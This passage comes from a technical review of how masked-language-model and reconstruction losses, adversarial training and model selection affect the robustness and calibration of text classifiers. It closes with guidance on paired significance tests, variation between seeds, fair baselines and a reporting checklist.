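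Their own method, NSF, also needs no group labels, and it does not reconstruct anything. It takes a classifier from standard training, finds the texts whose representation is closer to another class's centre than to their own class's centre, and treats them as the minority group. It then computes a new centre for each class, with equal weight for the minority and majority, rescales the representation to bring texts closer to these centres, and retrains the head. The extra steps took 16 seconds on MultiNLI.

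NSF scored 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. The CivilComments score is almost ten points above group DRO's, which is surprising for a method that doesn't use group labels, and it needs independent confirmation. Even without that result, the case that a reconstruction loss is the best way to help the worst group looks weaker than it did in 2023.

### What MLM and the penalty each contribute

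Results on the small version of CivilComments, which has 13,770 training comments, show how much each part of the method matters. The first column of numbers gives worst-group accuracy when Kulkarni and colleagues chose the model by average validation accuracy, and the second gives it when they chose by worst-group validation accuracy.

| Training | Chosen without group labels | Chosen with group labels |
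|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.6 | 67.4 |
| Penalty alone | 51.6 | 66.3 |
| MLM alone | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| MLM with penalty | 53.7 | 69.4 |
| Next-word prediction with penalty | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| JTT | 52.5 | 68.0 |

For text alone, the evidence for the penalty is weak. Without group labels, MLM did best on its own, and adding the penalty removed more than two thirds of its gain. With group labels, the penalty added 0.9 points. These results don't match the theory and the synthetic experiment, where reconstruction needs a tight limit on the shared representation and made performance on the worst group much worse without one. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend combining reconstruction with the penalty because only that version beat standard training in every comparison, including those on the Waterbirds images, where reconstruction without the penalty gained nothing.

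The differences between runs are also large. The 58.3% for MLM alone has a standard deviation of 6.6 points over five runs.

Group labels helped far more than any of these losses. With standard training, choosing the model by worst-group accuracy raised that accuracy from 51.6% to 67.4% and lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points. This required group labels for only 2,039 validation comments. When the spurious feature is known, labelling a small validation set may therefore help more than adding a reconstruction loss.

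### The role of pretraining

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a randomly initialized BERT. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 31.3% with MLM and the penalty and 31.1% with standard training, a gain of 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the pretrained BERT. They attribute the smaller gain to the lack of pretraining, which leaves the network too poor at reconstruction for the task to limit its use of a spurious feature.

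The results with group labels fit this explanation less well. The method scored 56.2% and standard training 54.0%, a gain of 2.2 points, which is about the same as the gain with pretraining. The image results fit it better. On Waterbirds, the method without pretraining scored 1.7% in the worst group when the model was chosen without group labels, below the 4.5% for standard training.

Pretraining also changed which method did best. With training from scratch on the small CivilComments set, JTT led by 3.6 points without group labels and by 2.5 with them. It fell behind MLM with the penalty when BERT was pretrained. Rankings from older studies that trained networks from scratch may therefore not apply to fine-tuning.

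### Diagnostic and edited test sets

The largest reported gains come from *Mask-tuning*, which Ghanbarzadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reusability of Pre-trained Language Models in Real-world Applications*, tested on the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BART (another pretrained model, which generates text as well as reading it). Mask-tuning doesn't classify the original text. For each batch, it does the following:

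1. Hide 5% of the words.
2. Have the network predict the hidden words, which gives the MLM loss.
3. Put the predicted words into the gaps and classify the resulting text, keeping the original label.
4. Minimise α L_MLM + (1 − α) L_class, with α between 0.6 and 0.8 depending on the task.

The NLI models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, the diagnostic set for word overlap. The paraphrase models were trained on Quora question pairs and tested on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Three other versions tested which parts of the method mattered. One added refilled texts to an ordinary training set, one trained on MLM first and classification afterwards, and one dropped the MLM loss but still classified refilled texts. The table gives percentage accuracy.

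| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | PAWS, BERT | PAWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.9 | 67.8 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| Refilled texts added to the training set | 57.0 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 42.1 |
| MLM first, then classification | 55.6 | 71.7 | 34.8 | 39.9 |
| Mask-tuning without the MLM loss | 50.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 41.0 |
| Mask-tuning | 69.5 | 75.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

Mask-tuning raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points without lowering its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI test data. Removing the MLM loss lowered the HANS score by 19 points for BERT and 10.5 for RoBERTa. These results are the best evidence so far that a reconstruction loss can reduce reliance on a shortcut, and that it needs to be trained together with classification.

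Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did not test a plain version of Mask-tuning that adds the MLM loss but classifies the original text, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain if the classifier never saw refilled texts. They attribute much of the gain to more varied training text. In a sample of refilled texts, a network trained on MLM alone restored the original word 76% of the time and chose a different but plausible word 18% of the time. With Mask-tuning, the figures were 37% and 60%. This shift toward different words suggests that the method works partly as data augmentation.

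This method shares the main weakness of word substitution, which is that a new word can change the correct label. In one example, *mumbles* became *cheer* in a negative comment about a film, but the label stayed negative. Hiding only 5% of the words probably keeps such cases uncommon.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues chose the masking rate for its performance on both ordinary and shifted data, so the gains they report partly reflect tuning on the test sets. They also give only overall accuracy on HANS, without separate figures for entailments and non-entailments, so accuracy may have fallen on one of the two even if it rose overall.

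Some scores were still low after training. PAWS has two labels, so 46.7% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, scored 73.7% on PAWS with a few examples in its prompt. On the human-written examples in adversarial NLI, Mask-tuning raised BERT from 24.1% to 26.3% and RoBERTa from 31.2% to 37.4%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The gains on two sets of edited film reviews were smaller but more consistent, at 1.3 to 4.0 points for BERT and RoBERTa.

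### Accuracy and calibration on new sources

Keeping the MLM loss during fine-tuning can make a classifier's confidence more reliable even when its accuracy stays the same. A classifier is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

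ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) used ten bins.

Fine-tuning damaged RoBERTa's calibration. The pretrained model was fairly well calibrated when it predicted hidden words, with a calibration error of 2.7 points on MultiNLI text. After three epochs of fine-tuning to detect duplicate Quora questions, it was almost 100% confident about Wikipedia passages, which are unrelated to that task.

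He et al. then added an MLM loss to fine-tuning in two ways. One used the text of the labelled training examples. The other used Wikipedia text from pretraining and trained the network to match the probabilities that the original pretrained network gave to each possible word, rather than to predict the hidden words themselves. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE on a dataset other than the training one, both in percentage points and averaged over five runs.

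| Trained on → tested on | Standard | MLM on task text | MLM on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 79.9 / 4.1 | 79.9 / 1.3 | 79.4 / 1.2 |
| Quora questions → Twitter paraphrases | 86.2 / 10.1 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 86.5 / 1.3 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG (choosing how a passage continues) | 43.0 / 8.8 | 43.8 / 7.6 | 44.8 / 5.2 |

Calibration improved in every case, but accuracy barely changed on the first two tasks. The MLM loss brought no improvement with SNLI and MultiNLI, in contrast to the large gains on HANS. An ordinary change of genre leaves less room for improvement than a test built around one shortcut.

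The Twitter result would matter most to a user. If standard training makes the classifier overconfident throughout, an error of 10 points means it is about 96% confident on average but right 86% of the time. With MLM on Wikipedia, confidence and accuracy are almost equal, so a moderator could send the uncertain cases to a person and trust the rest more. He and colleagues changed both the text and the target between the two columns, so the comparison can't show which caused the extra improvement.

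Other methods also give this benefit. Penalising distance from the pretrained parameters gave an even lower error on MultiNLI (0.9), though it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, had errors of 1.4, 4.0 and 1.9 on the three test sets and did better than either MLM version on HellaSWAG. Combining the Wikipedia version with label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain, reduced its HellaSWAG error to 1.6.

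### Recovering words from perturbed embeddings

Qiu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder*, joined a reconstruction loss to adversarial training. Their method, RAR (Reconstruction from Adversarial Representations), uses ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT with 11.7 million parameters:

1. FreeLB perturbs the embeddings.
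2. The encoder turns the perturbed embeddings into one vector for the whole text and one for each word piece.
3. The classification head predicts the label from the text's vector.
4. A small reconstruction head predicts the original word piece at every position. It has two linear layers, and the last one reuses the table of embeddings, so the head adds only about 1% to the number of parameters.
5. Training minimises L_class + 0.1 L_rec.

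No words are missing from the input, so the reconstruction task may be much easier than masked language modeling. On two of the four datasets, the perturbation started at zero and was updated in three steps of length 0.01. If the embeddings of different words are much further apart than that, the network can recover nearly every word from its own perturbed embedding, without using the context. Qiu and colleagues argue that the task requires an understanding of the whole sentence, but they didn't test this.

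They compared RAR with another of their methods, CARL (Contrastive Adversarial Representation Learning). CARL also starts from FreeLB, but it pulls the representations of the original and perturbed texts together and pushes both away from those of texts with other labels, rather than recovering words. The table gives percentage accuracy on unperturbed text, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Standard | FreeLB | RAR | CARL |
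|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.16 | 93.23 | 93.73 | 93.77 |
| Yahoo! Answers (topics) | 73.93 | 74.28 | 74.88 | 74.65 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.55 | 93.93 | 94.40 | 94.55 |
| AG's News (topics) | 89.90 | 90.85 | 91.75 | 92.05 |

RAR improved on FreeLB by 0.47 to 0.90 points. The smallest gain, on Yelp, amounts to about nine of the 2,000 test reviews. These gains alone don't establish whether differences of this size are reliable.

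Qiu and colleagues also attacked the AG's News classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD). They measured how far the attack moved each text's representation and how accurate the classifier remained. The distances are for the stronger of the two attacks they used to measure them.

| Training | Distance moved | Accuracy, radius 0.02 | Accuracy, radius 0.075 | Accuracy, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
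| Standard | 8.4 | 86.6% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| FreeLB | 6.5 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| RAR | 5.1 | 89.8% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| CARL | 5.3 | 90.0% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

RAR kept the representations closest to the originals, but CARL was more accurate under every attack. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CARL's task is more like classification, since both use the vector for the whole text, while RAR works on individual words. Another likely reason is that CARL also pushes the classes apart, so a representation can move slightly further without crossing the boundary between them.

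RAR's advantage over FreeLB under attack may come entirely from its higher accuracy on unperturbed text. Attacks at radius 0.1 lowered RAR's accuracy by 13.2 points, FreeLB's by 12.9 and CARL's by 12.0, so the reconstruction loss made the classifier slightly more accurate but not more resistant to attack.

Qiu and colleagues tested RAR only on four datasets whose training and test texts come from the same source. Their results show that the two methods can work together on familiar text, but provide no evidence that the combination helps under distribution shift.

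### Generative classifiers and larger models

Kulkarni and colleagues advise reusing a model's own pretraining task as the reconstruction loss. Many current language models read text from left to right and learn by predicting the next word, so next-word prediction would be the natural choice for them, rather than masked language modelling. Next-word prediction did not help BERT on CivilComments, but Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT learned to use context on both sides of a word.

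Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, went further and made next-word prediction the entire training objective. They put a marker for the correct label at the start of each text and trained a small model with the design of Llama, Meta's family of language models, to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, the model reads it once with each possible label in front, and the label that makes the words most probable wins. The score for label y is

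Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

This model doesn't use an added loss like the others, but the hope behind it is the same. An ordinary classifier gets little further training signal once a spurious feature is enough to predict most labels, whereas this model is still trained to account for the rest of the text.

The score also limits the influence of a single word. Suppose a harmless comment contains an identity term that is three times as probable after the toxic marker as after the harmless one, and the rest of the comment is five times as probable after the harmless marker. The term adds log 3, or 1.1, in favour of toxic, and the rest adds log 5, or 1.6, in favour of harmless, so the model classifies the comment correctly. The head of an ordinary classifier could give the term enough weight to outweigh the rest of the comment.

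On CivilComments, the generative classifier scored 61.4% in the worst group, compared with 53.3% for standard training and 55.6% for JTT. But its average accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training, so a user who cares about most comments as well as the worst group might reasonably choose another method. Part of this drop in average accuracy may come from the decision rule, which ignores that toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones. All these models were trained from scratch, and the other methods used a different type of network, so the experiment doesn't show what the generative approach would add to a pretrained classifier.

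Another approach adds a stage of masked training to a pretrained left-to-right model. *DECSELFMASK* (2026) does this for Llama 3 and Qwen3 with unlabelled text, using the model's own relevance scores to guide which parts to mask. The experiments cover 136 medical classification tasks, plus two held-out tasks to test whether the learned representations transfer. Unlike the tests above, this transfer test changes the task as well as the text.

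The choice of output layer alone makes a large difference in these models. With a classification head, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 11.2 points higher in macro F1, which weights every class equally, than with standard fine-tuning without one. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the difference was 2.4 points. A fair test of a reconstruction loss on a large model therefore has to use the same output layer with and without the loss.

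## Telling a gain from noise

Many of the gains reported for these methods are between half a point and three points. A difference of that size can come from the training method, but also from random choices in a training run, from the particular examples in the test set, or from one method having had more tuning than the other. The following procedure helps to separate these causes:

1. Before training, name the test sets and write down the rule for choosing settings and *checkpoints* (copies of the network saved at different points in training).
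2. Give standard training as many trial settings and as much computing time as the new method.
3. Train each method several times with different *seeds*. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.
4. On each test set, compare the methods example by example with a paired test.
5. Check whether the gain appears on most of the test sets, and whether any group has lost accuracy.

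Few published comparisons in this field include all five steps, but the published numbers often allow a partial check.

### Paired tests

When two classifiers take the same test, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart. Let b be the number that only the new classifier gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right. McNemar's test computes

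χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two classifiers were equally accurate, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A given gain, b − c, is stronger evidence when the classifiers disagree on fewer examples.

Qiu and colleagues report that RAR, which adds word reconstruction to FreeLB, beat FreeLB by 0.90 points on AG's News, or 18 of the 2,000 test articles. For one pair of classifiers, a gain of 18 is significant at the 5% level only if exactly one of them is right on at most 84 articles, because 18²/84 is 3.86, just above the cutoff of 3.84. They don't report that number. They also tested RAR on three other datasets, which makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by four is a simple correction for this, and it lowers the limit from 84 articles to about 50.

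RAR's gain of 0.50 points over FreeLB on SST-2 amounts to about four of the 872 sentences. Even if the two classifiers disagreed on only four sentences and RAR was right on all of them, equally accurate classifiers would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Qiu and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise from training, but every run was scored on the same 872 sentences. Those sentences were also the development set, so the score is not independent of the choice of settings.

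Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend working out before an experiment how large a gain the test set can detect (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). The *power* of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real gain of a given size, and researchers often take 80% as the minimum. The table shows their estimate of the gain a new model would need over the best model of May 2020 to reach 80% power, and the average gain claimed in the papers they surveyed.

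| Dataset | Test examples | Gain needed (points) | Average gain claimed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Quora question pairs | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the 872 sentences that Qiu and colleagues used, a gain would need to be about 1.5 points to be distinguishable from noise, assuming the same rate of disagreement as on the official SST-2 test set.

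Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In a small test, only an unusually large observed difference is significant, so the published figure tends to exaggerate the true gain. A very large test, by contrast, can make a gain of just a tenth of a point significant. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing systems, therefore recommends reporting the effect size as well as the p-value.

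### How much results vary between seeds

McNemar's test compares two trained classifiers. A significant result doesn't establish that one training method is better than the other, because a different seed would have produced a different classifier.

The random seed often makes little difference on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on MRPC. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but most of this came from the limited number of test examples. With unlimited similar examples, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points. Seeds in the top 15% on validation data were 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing seeds by validation score barely helped. The larger BERT was much less stable, with corresponding standard deviations of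 2.24 and 2.08 points.

Seeds can matter far more under distribution shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. On ordinary MultiNLI data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

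With that much variation, a single run per method is almost useless for comparing methods on this kind of example. The difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. Averaging five runs per method would reduce it to about 7.6 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random choices determine which one a run reaches. Later research reviewed in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, finding that the runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and the runs that failed badly were in separate basins, or low regions, of the training loss.

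The 100 runs also help in judging RAR's result on AG's News. On ordinary MultiNLI data, two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples on average. The error rate on AG's News is about half as high, so two runs of one method might disagree on 70 to 80 of the 2,000 articles. That rough guess puts RAR's gain close to the limit of 84, before any correction for testing on four datasets.

### Why diagnostic sets are unstable

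Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and tested them on a wider range of data. BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on ordinary MultiNLI data, 1.51 on HANS as a whole and 3.76 on a set that tests numerical reasoning. The HANS figure is much lower than McCoy's 12 points because it averages over every kind of HANS example, and accuracy on most kinds varies little.

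Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues reported that Mask-tuning raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points. That is about six times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs (2.1 points), so random seeds are unlikely to explain the gain unless Mask-tuning itself makes training much less stable.

Zhou and colleagues explain the instability by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if not, and let N be the number of examples. Then

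Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ over i < j of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term measures how much predictions on individual examples change, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second measures how much predictions on different examples change together, and it may not shrink. For BERT on HANS, the square root of the first term was 0.10 points and that of the second was 1.51. HANS sentences come from templates, so a run that classifies one sentence correctly tends to get others from the same template right.

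Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples and the classifier gets each one right in half of all runs. If the examples vary independently, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. If they form ten independent blocks of 100, and the examples within a block are always all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is 16 points.

McNemar's test treats every example as independent evidence, but many HANS examples come from the same templates. The test can therefore give a very small p-value for a difference that another pair of random seeds would reverse. Generating more sentences from the same templates does not solve this, but more training runs and more varied test text both help. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both the variance from individual examples and the covariance between examples.

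### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same problem, with a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on RTE, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed did best across tasks, not even 42, which some people in machine learning believe gives better results.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared fine-tuning recipes without checking how much a single recipe's results varied. When the researchers repeated one recipe with different seeds, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test examples. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to detect reliably. An error bar based only on test-set size would have left out the larger source of noise.

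Fine-tuning the same public BERT with many seeds doesn't show how much results depend on pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that results would vary more if pretraining were repeated too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this on an artificial task. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did.

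The networks' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed groups of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 seeds each. For most of the seven, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The effect may be a different size in real text classifiers. Still, if a method is tested on only one pretrained network, its gain may come from an interaction with that network, so the comparison is worth repeating on at least one other.

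### Checking the CivilComments gains

When a paper gives the mean and standard deviation over several runs, anyone can estimate the uncertainty in a gain. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over k runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / k)

Kulkarni and colleagues ran each method five times on their small version of CivilComments. When they chose models without group labels, adding an MLM loss raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% (standard deviation 5.6) to 58.3% (6.6). This 6.7-point gain has a standard error of √((5.6² + 6.6²)/5), or about 3.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for their other comparisons with standard training.

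| Added loss | Model chosen | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | Without group labels | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| MLM with penalty | Without group labels | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| MLM | With group labels | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MLM with penalty | With group labels | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With five runs per method, a gain must be at least 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these gains is that large.

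The results don't rule out an effect of the MLM loss either. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gain runs from about −2 to +16 points, which is compatible with anything from a small decline to a very large benefit. If the true gain is 6.7 points and runs vary as much as they did here, about 14 runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

### The effect of model selection

In this experiment, the rule for choosing the model mattered far more than the training method. Choosing by worst-group instead of average validation accuracy raised the score of standard training by 15.8 points (from 51.6% to 67.4%), while replacing standard training with MLM plus the penalty raised it by only about 2 points under either rule.

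A comparison that changes both the training method and the model selection rule can be very misleading. MLM with the penalty scored 69.4% when the model was selected using group labels. That is 17.8 points higher than standard training with the model selected without group labels, but 15.8 of those points come from the selection rule.

The same is true of methods other than MLM. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that choosing settings by average validation accuracy sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on two image datasets for all three methods it tested that need no group labels in training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that group information matters more for choosing the model than for training it.

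A method described as needing no group labels should not use them for model selection either. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes dividing the validation examples into cells by their true label and the label predicted by a deliberately biased classifier. The selection score is the average of the cells' accuracies, with each cell weighted equally. In toxicity detection, one cell would contain harmless comments that the biased classifier labels toxic, which should include many with identity terms. A checkpoint that misclassifies those comments then scores badly even if they are rare.

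#### Tuning on the shifted test set

Researchers often choose settings or checkpoints using the same kind of shifted data they later report results on, which can raise scores even when the training method stays the same. Zhou and colleagues chose BERT checkpoints using 80% of a diagnostic set and tested them on the other 20%. Compared with choosing by ordinary MultiNLI accuracy, this raised the average score from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical set.

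They tried this because ordinary validation accuracy predicts diagnostic accuracy poorly. During training, scores on the standard NLI validation sets had rank correlations above 0.95 with one another, but low correlations with scores on many of the diagnostic sets.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues chose Mask-tuning's masking rate partly on shifted data, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose VIBERT's settings on labelled examples from each test source. Choosing settings this way is a reasonable test of what a user could achieve with some labelled examples from the new source, as long as standard training is tuned on the same data, but it overstates the gain for a user who has no such examples.

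### Weak baselines and unequal effort

A new method usually has more settings than standard training, so researchers try more versions of it. For the text datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues list two learning rates and four batch sizes for standard training, which makes 8 combinations. For MLM with the penalty, they kept the best learning rate from standard training but tried three weights for each of the two added terms, which makes 36 combinations with the four batch sizes.

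Extra attempts may find better settings, but they also raise the best score by chance. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On the data used for selection, the best of 8 attempts will be about 2.8 points above the average, and the best of 36 about 4.2 points above it. The method with more attempts then appears 1.4 points better, even though its settings are no better. Separate test data removes the part of this advantage that comes from chance in the validation examples. The rest comes from picking a run that really is better because of a lucky seed, and training the chosen settings again with new seeds removes it.

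Tuning effort is harder to judge when part of it was manual. Qiu and colleagues tuned FreeLB on each dataset with a coarse grid search, then refined the settings by hand and used the same ones for RAR. The comparison between RAR and FreeLB is therefore fairer than the comparison of either with standard training, for which they describe no similar search. One remedy from earlier research, listed by Dhar and colleagues, is to plot each method's performance against the amount of tuning it received.

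Extra computing time can also account for part of a gain. Longer pretraining alone accounted for 0.5 points of ALUM's 1.3-point gain on MultiNLI. If an added loss doubles the training compute, the baseline should get the same compute, for example through more tuning or longer training.

Copying a baseline from another paper can create a false gain or hide a real one. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues measured 56.9% on HANS for BERT with standard training, while Zhou and colleagues measured 61.6% on a fifth of the same set. That 4.7-point difference is larger than many reported improvements.

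Running more seeds does not correct a mismatched baseline. If both of Kulkarni and colleagues' figures for the full CivilComments dataset are averages over five runs, the gain of 6.9 points from MLM with the penalty is about four times its standard error, making it the most statistically significant gain in their text experiments. But it is also one of the least trustworthy, because they copied the figure for standard training from another study, whose set-up probably differed from theirs.

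Simple methods also make good baselines. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the classes or groups in the training data, by discarding or reweighting examples, matched the worst-group accuracy of the best specialised methods. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, deleting random words during training produced much of the gain on adversarial text that more elaborate methods did.

### Averages that hide losses

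An average gain over several datasets can combine an improvement for some users with a loss for others. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment tests, FreeLB gained 1.5 points on film reviews but lost 2.0 on tweets. The same can happen within a single dataset, such as HANS. If a method raises accuracy by 20 points on the non-entailments and lowers it by 15 on the entailments, the overall score rises by 2.5 points, although the classifier may only be predicting entailment less often.

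Counting wins across datasets is a useful check, but most studies have too few datasets for it. RAR beat FreeLB on all four of its datasets. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight. Reaching significance at the 5% level would take six wins out of six.

VIBERT beat standard fine-tuning on 13 of 15 NLI test sets. A result at least that one-sided would happen less than 1% of the time if each test set were an independent coin toss, but the strengths and weaknesses of a single training run can affect many test sets at once. Choosing the settings separately for each test set also made wins more likely. Adding test sets therefore doesn't remove the need for repeated runs and a fixed selection rule.

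### A reporting checklist

Dhar and colleagues compared 22 recurring concerns about evaluation with the checklists that institutions give to researchers, and found that many of the concerns receive no explicit attention there. For adversarial training or a reconstruction loss, a report should include the following:

- **Test data:** the size and source of each test set, and whether anyone used it, or similar data, to make decisions.
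- **Selection rule:** how the researchers chose settings and checkpoints, when they fixed the rule, and whether it used group labels. If it did, give the results without them as well.
- **Tuning:** the range and number of settings tried for every method, including standard training, and any manual tuning.
- **Compute:** the training time for each method, and the result of giving standard training the same time.
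- **Runs:** the number of seeds, the score of every run, and results from at least two pretrained networks. Failed runs count too.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for each gain that reflects variation between runs, and the two disagreement counts (b and c) for each paired test.
- **Number of comparisons:** every comparison made, including those that showed no gain, and any correction to the significance threshold.
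- **Power:** the smallest gain that each test set and number of runs could reliably detect, worked out before the experiment.
- **Separate results:** accuracy on familiar text, on each shifted dataset and in each group, with entailments and non-entailments shown separately for HANS.
- **Controls:** random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, or the same network with the weight of the reconstruction loss set to zero.
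- **Baselines:** which figures come from other papers, and how those set-ups differ.
- **Predictions:** the predicted label for every test example in every run, so that other researchers can do their own paired tests.
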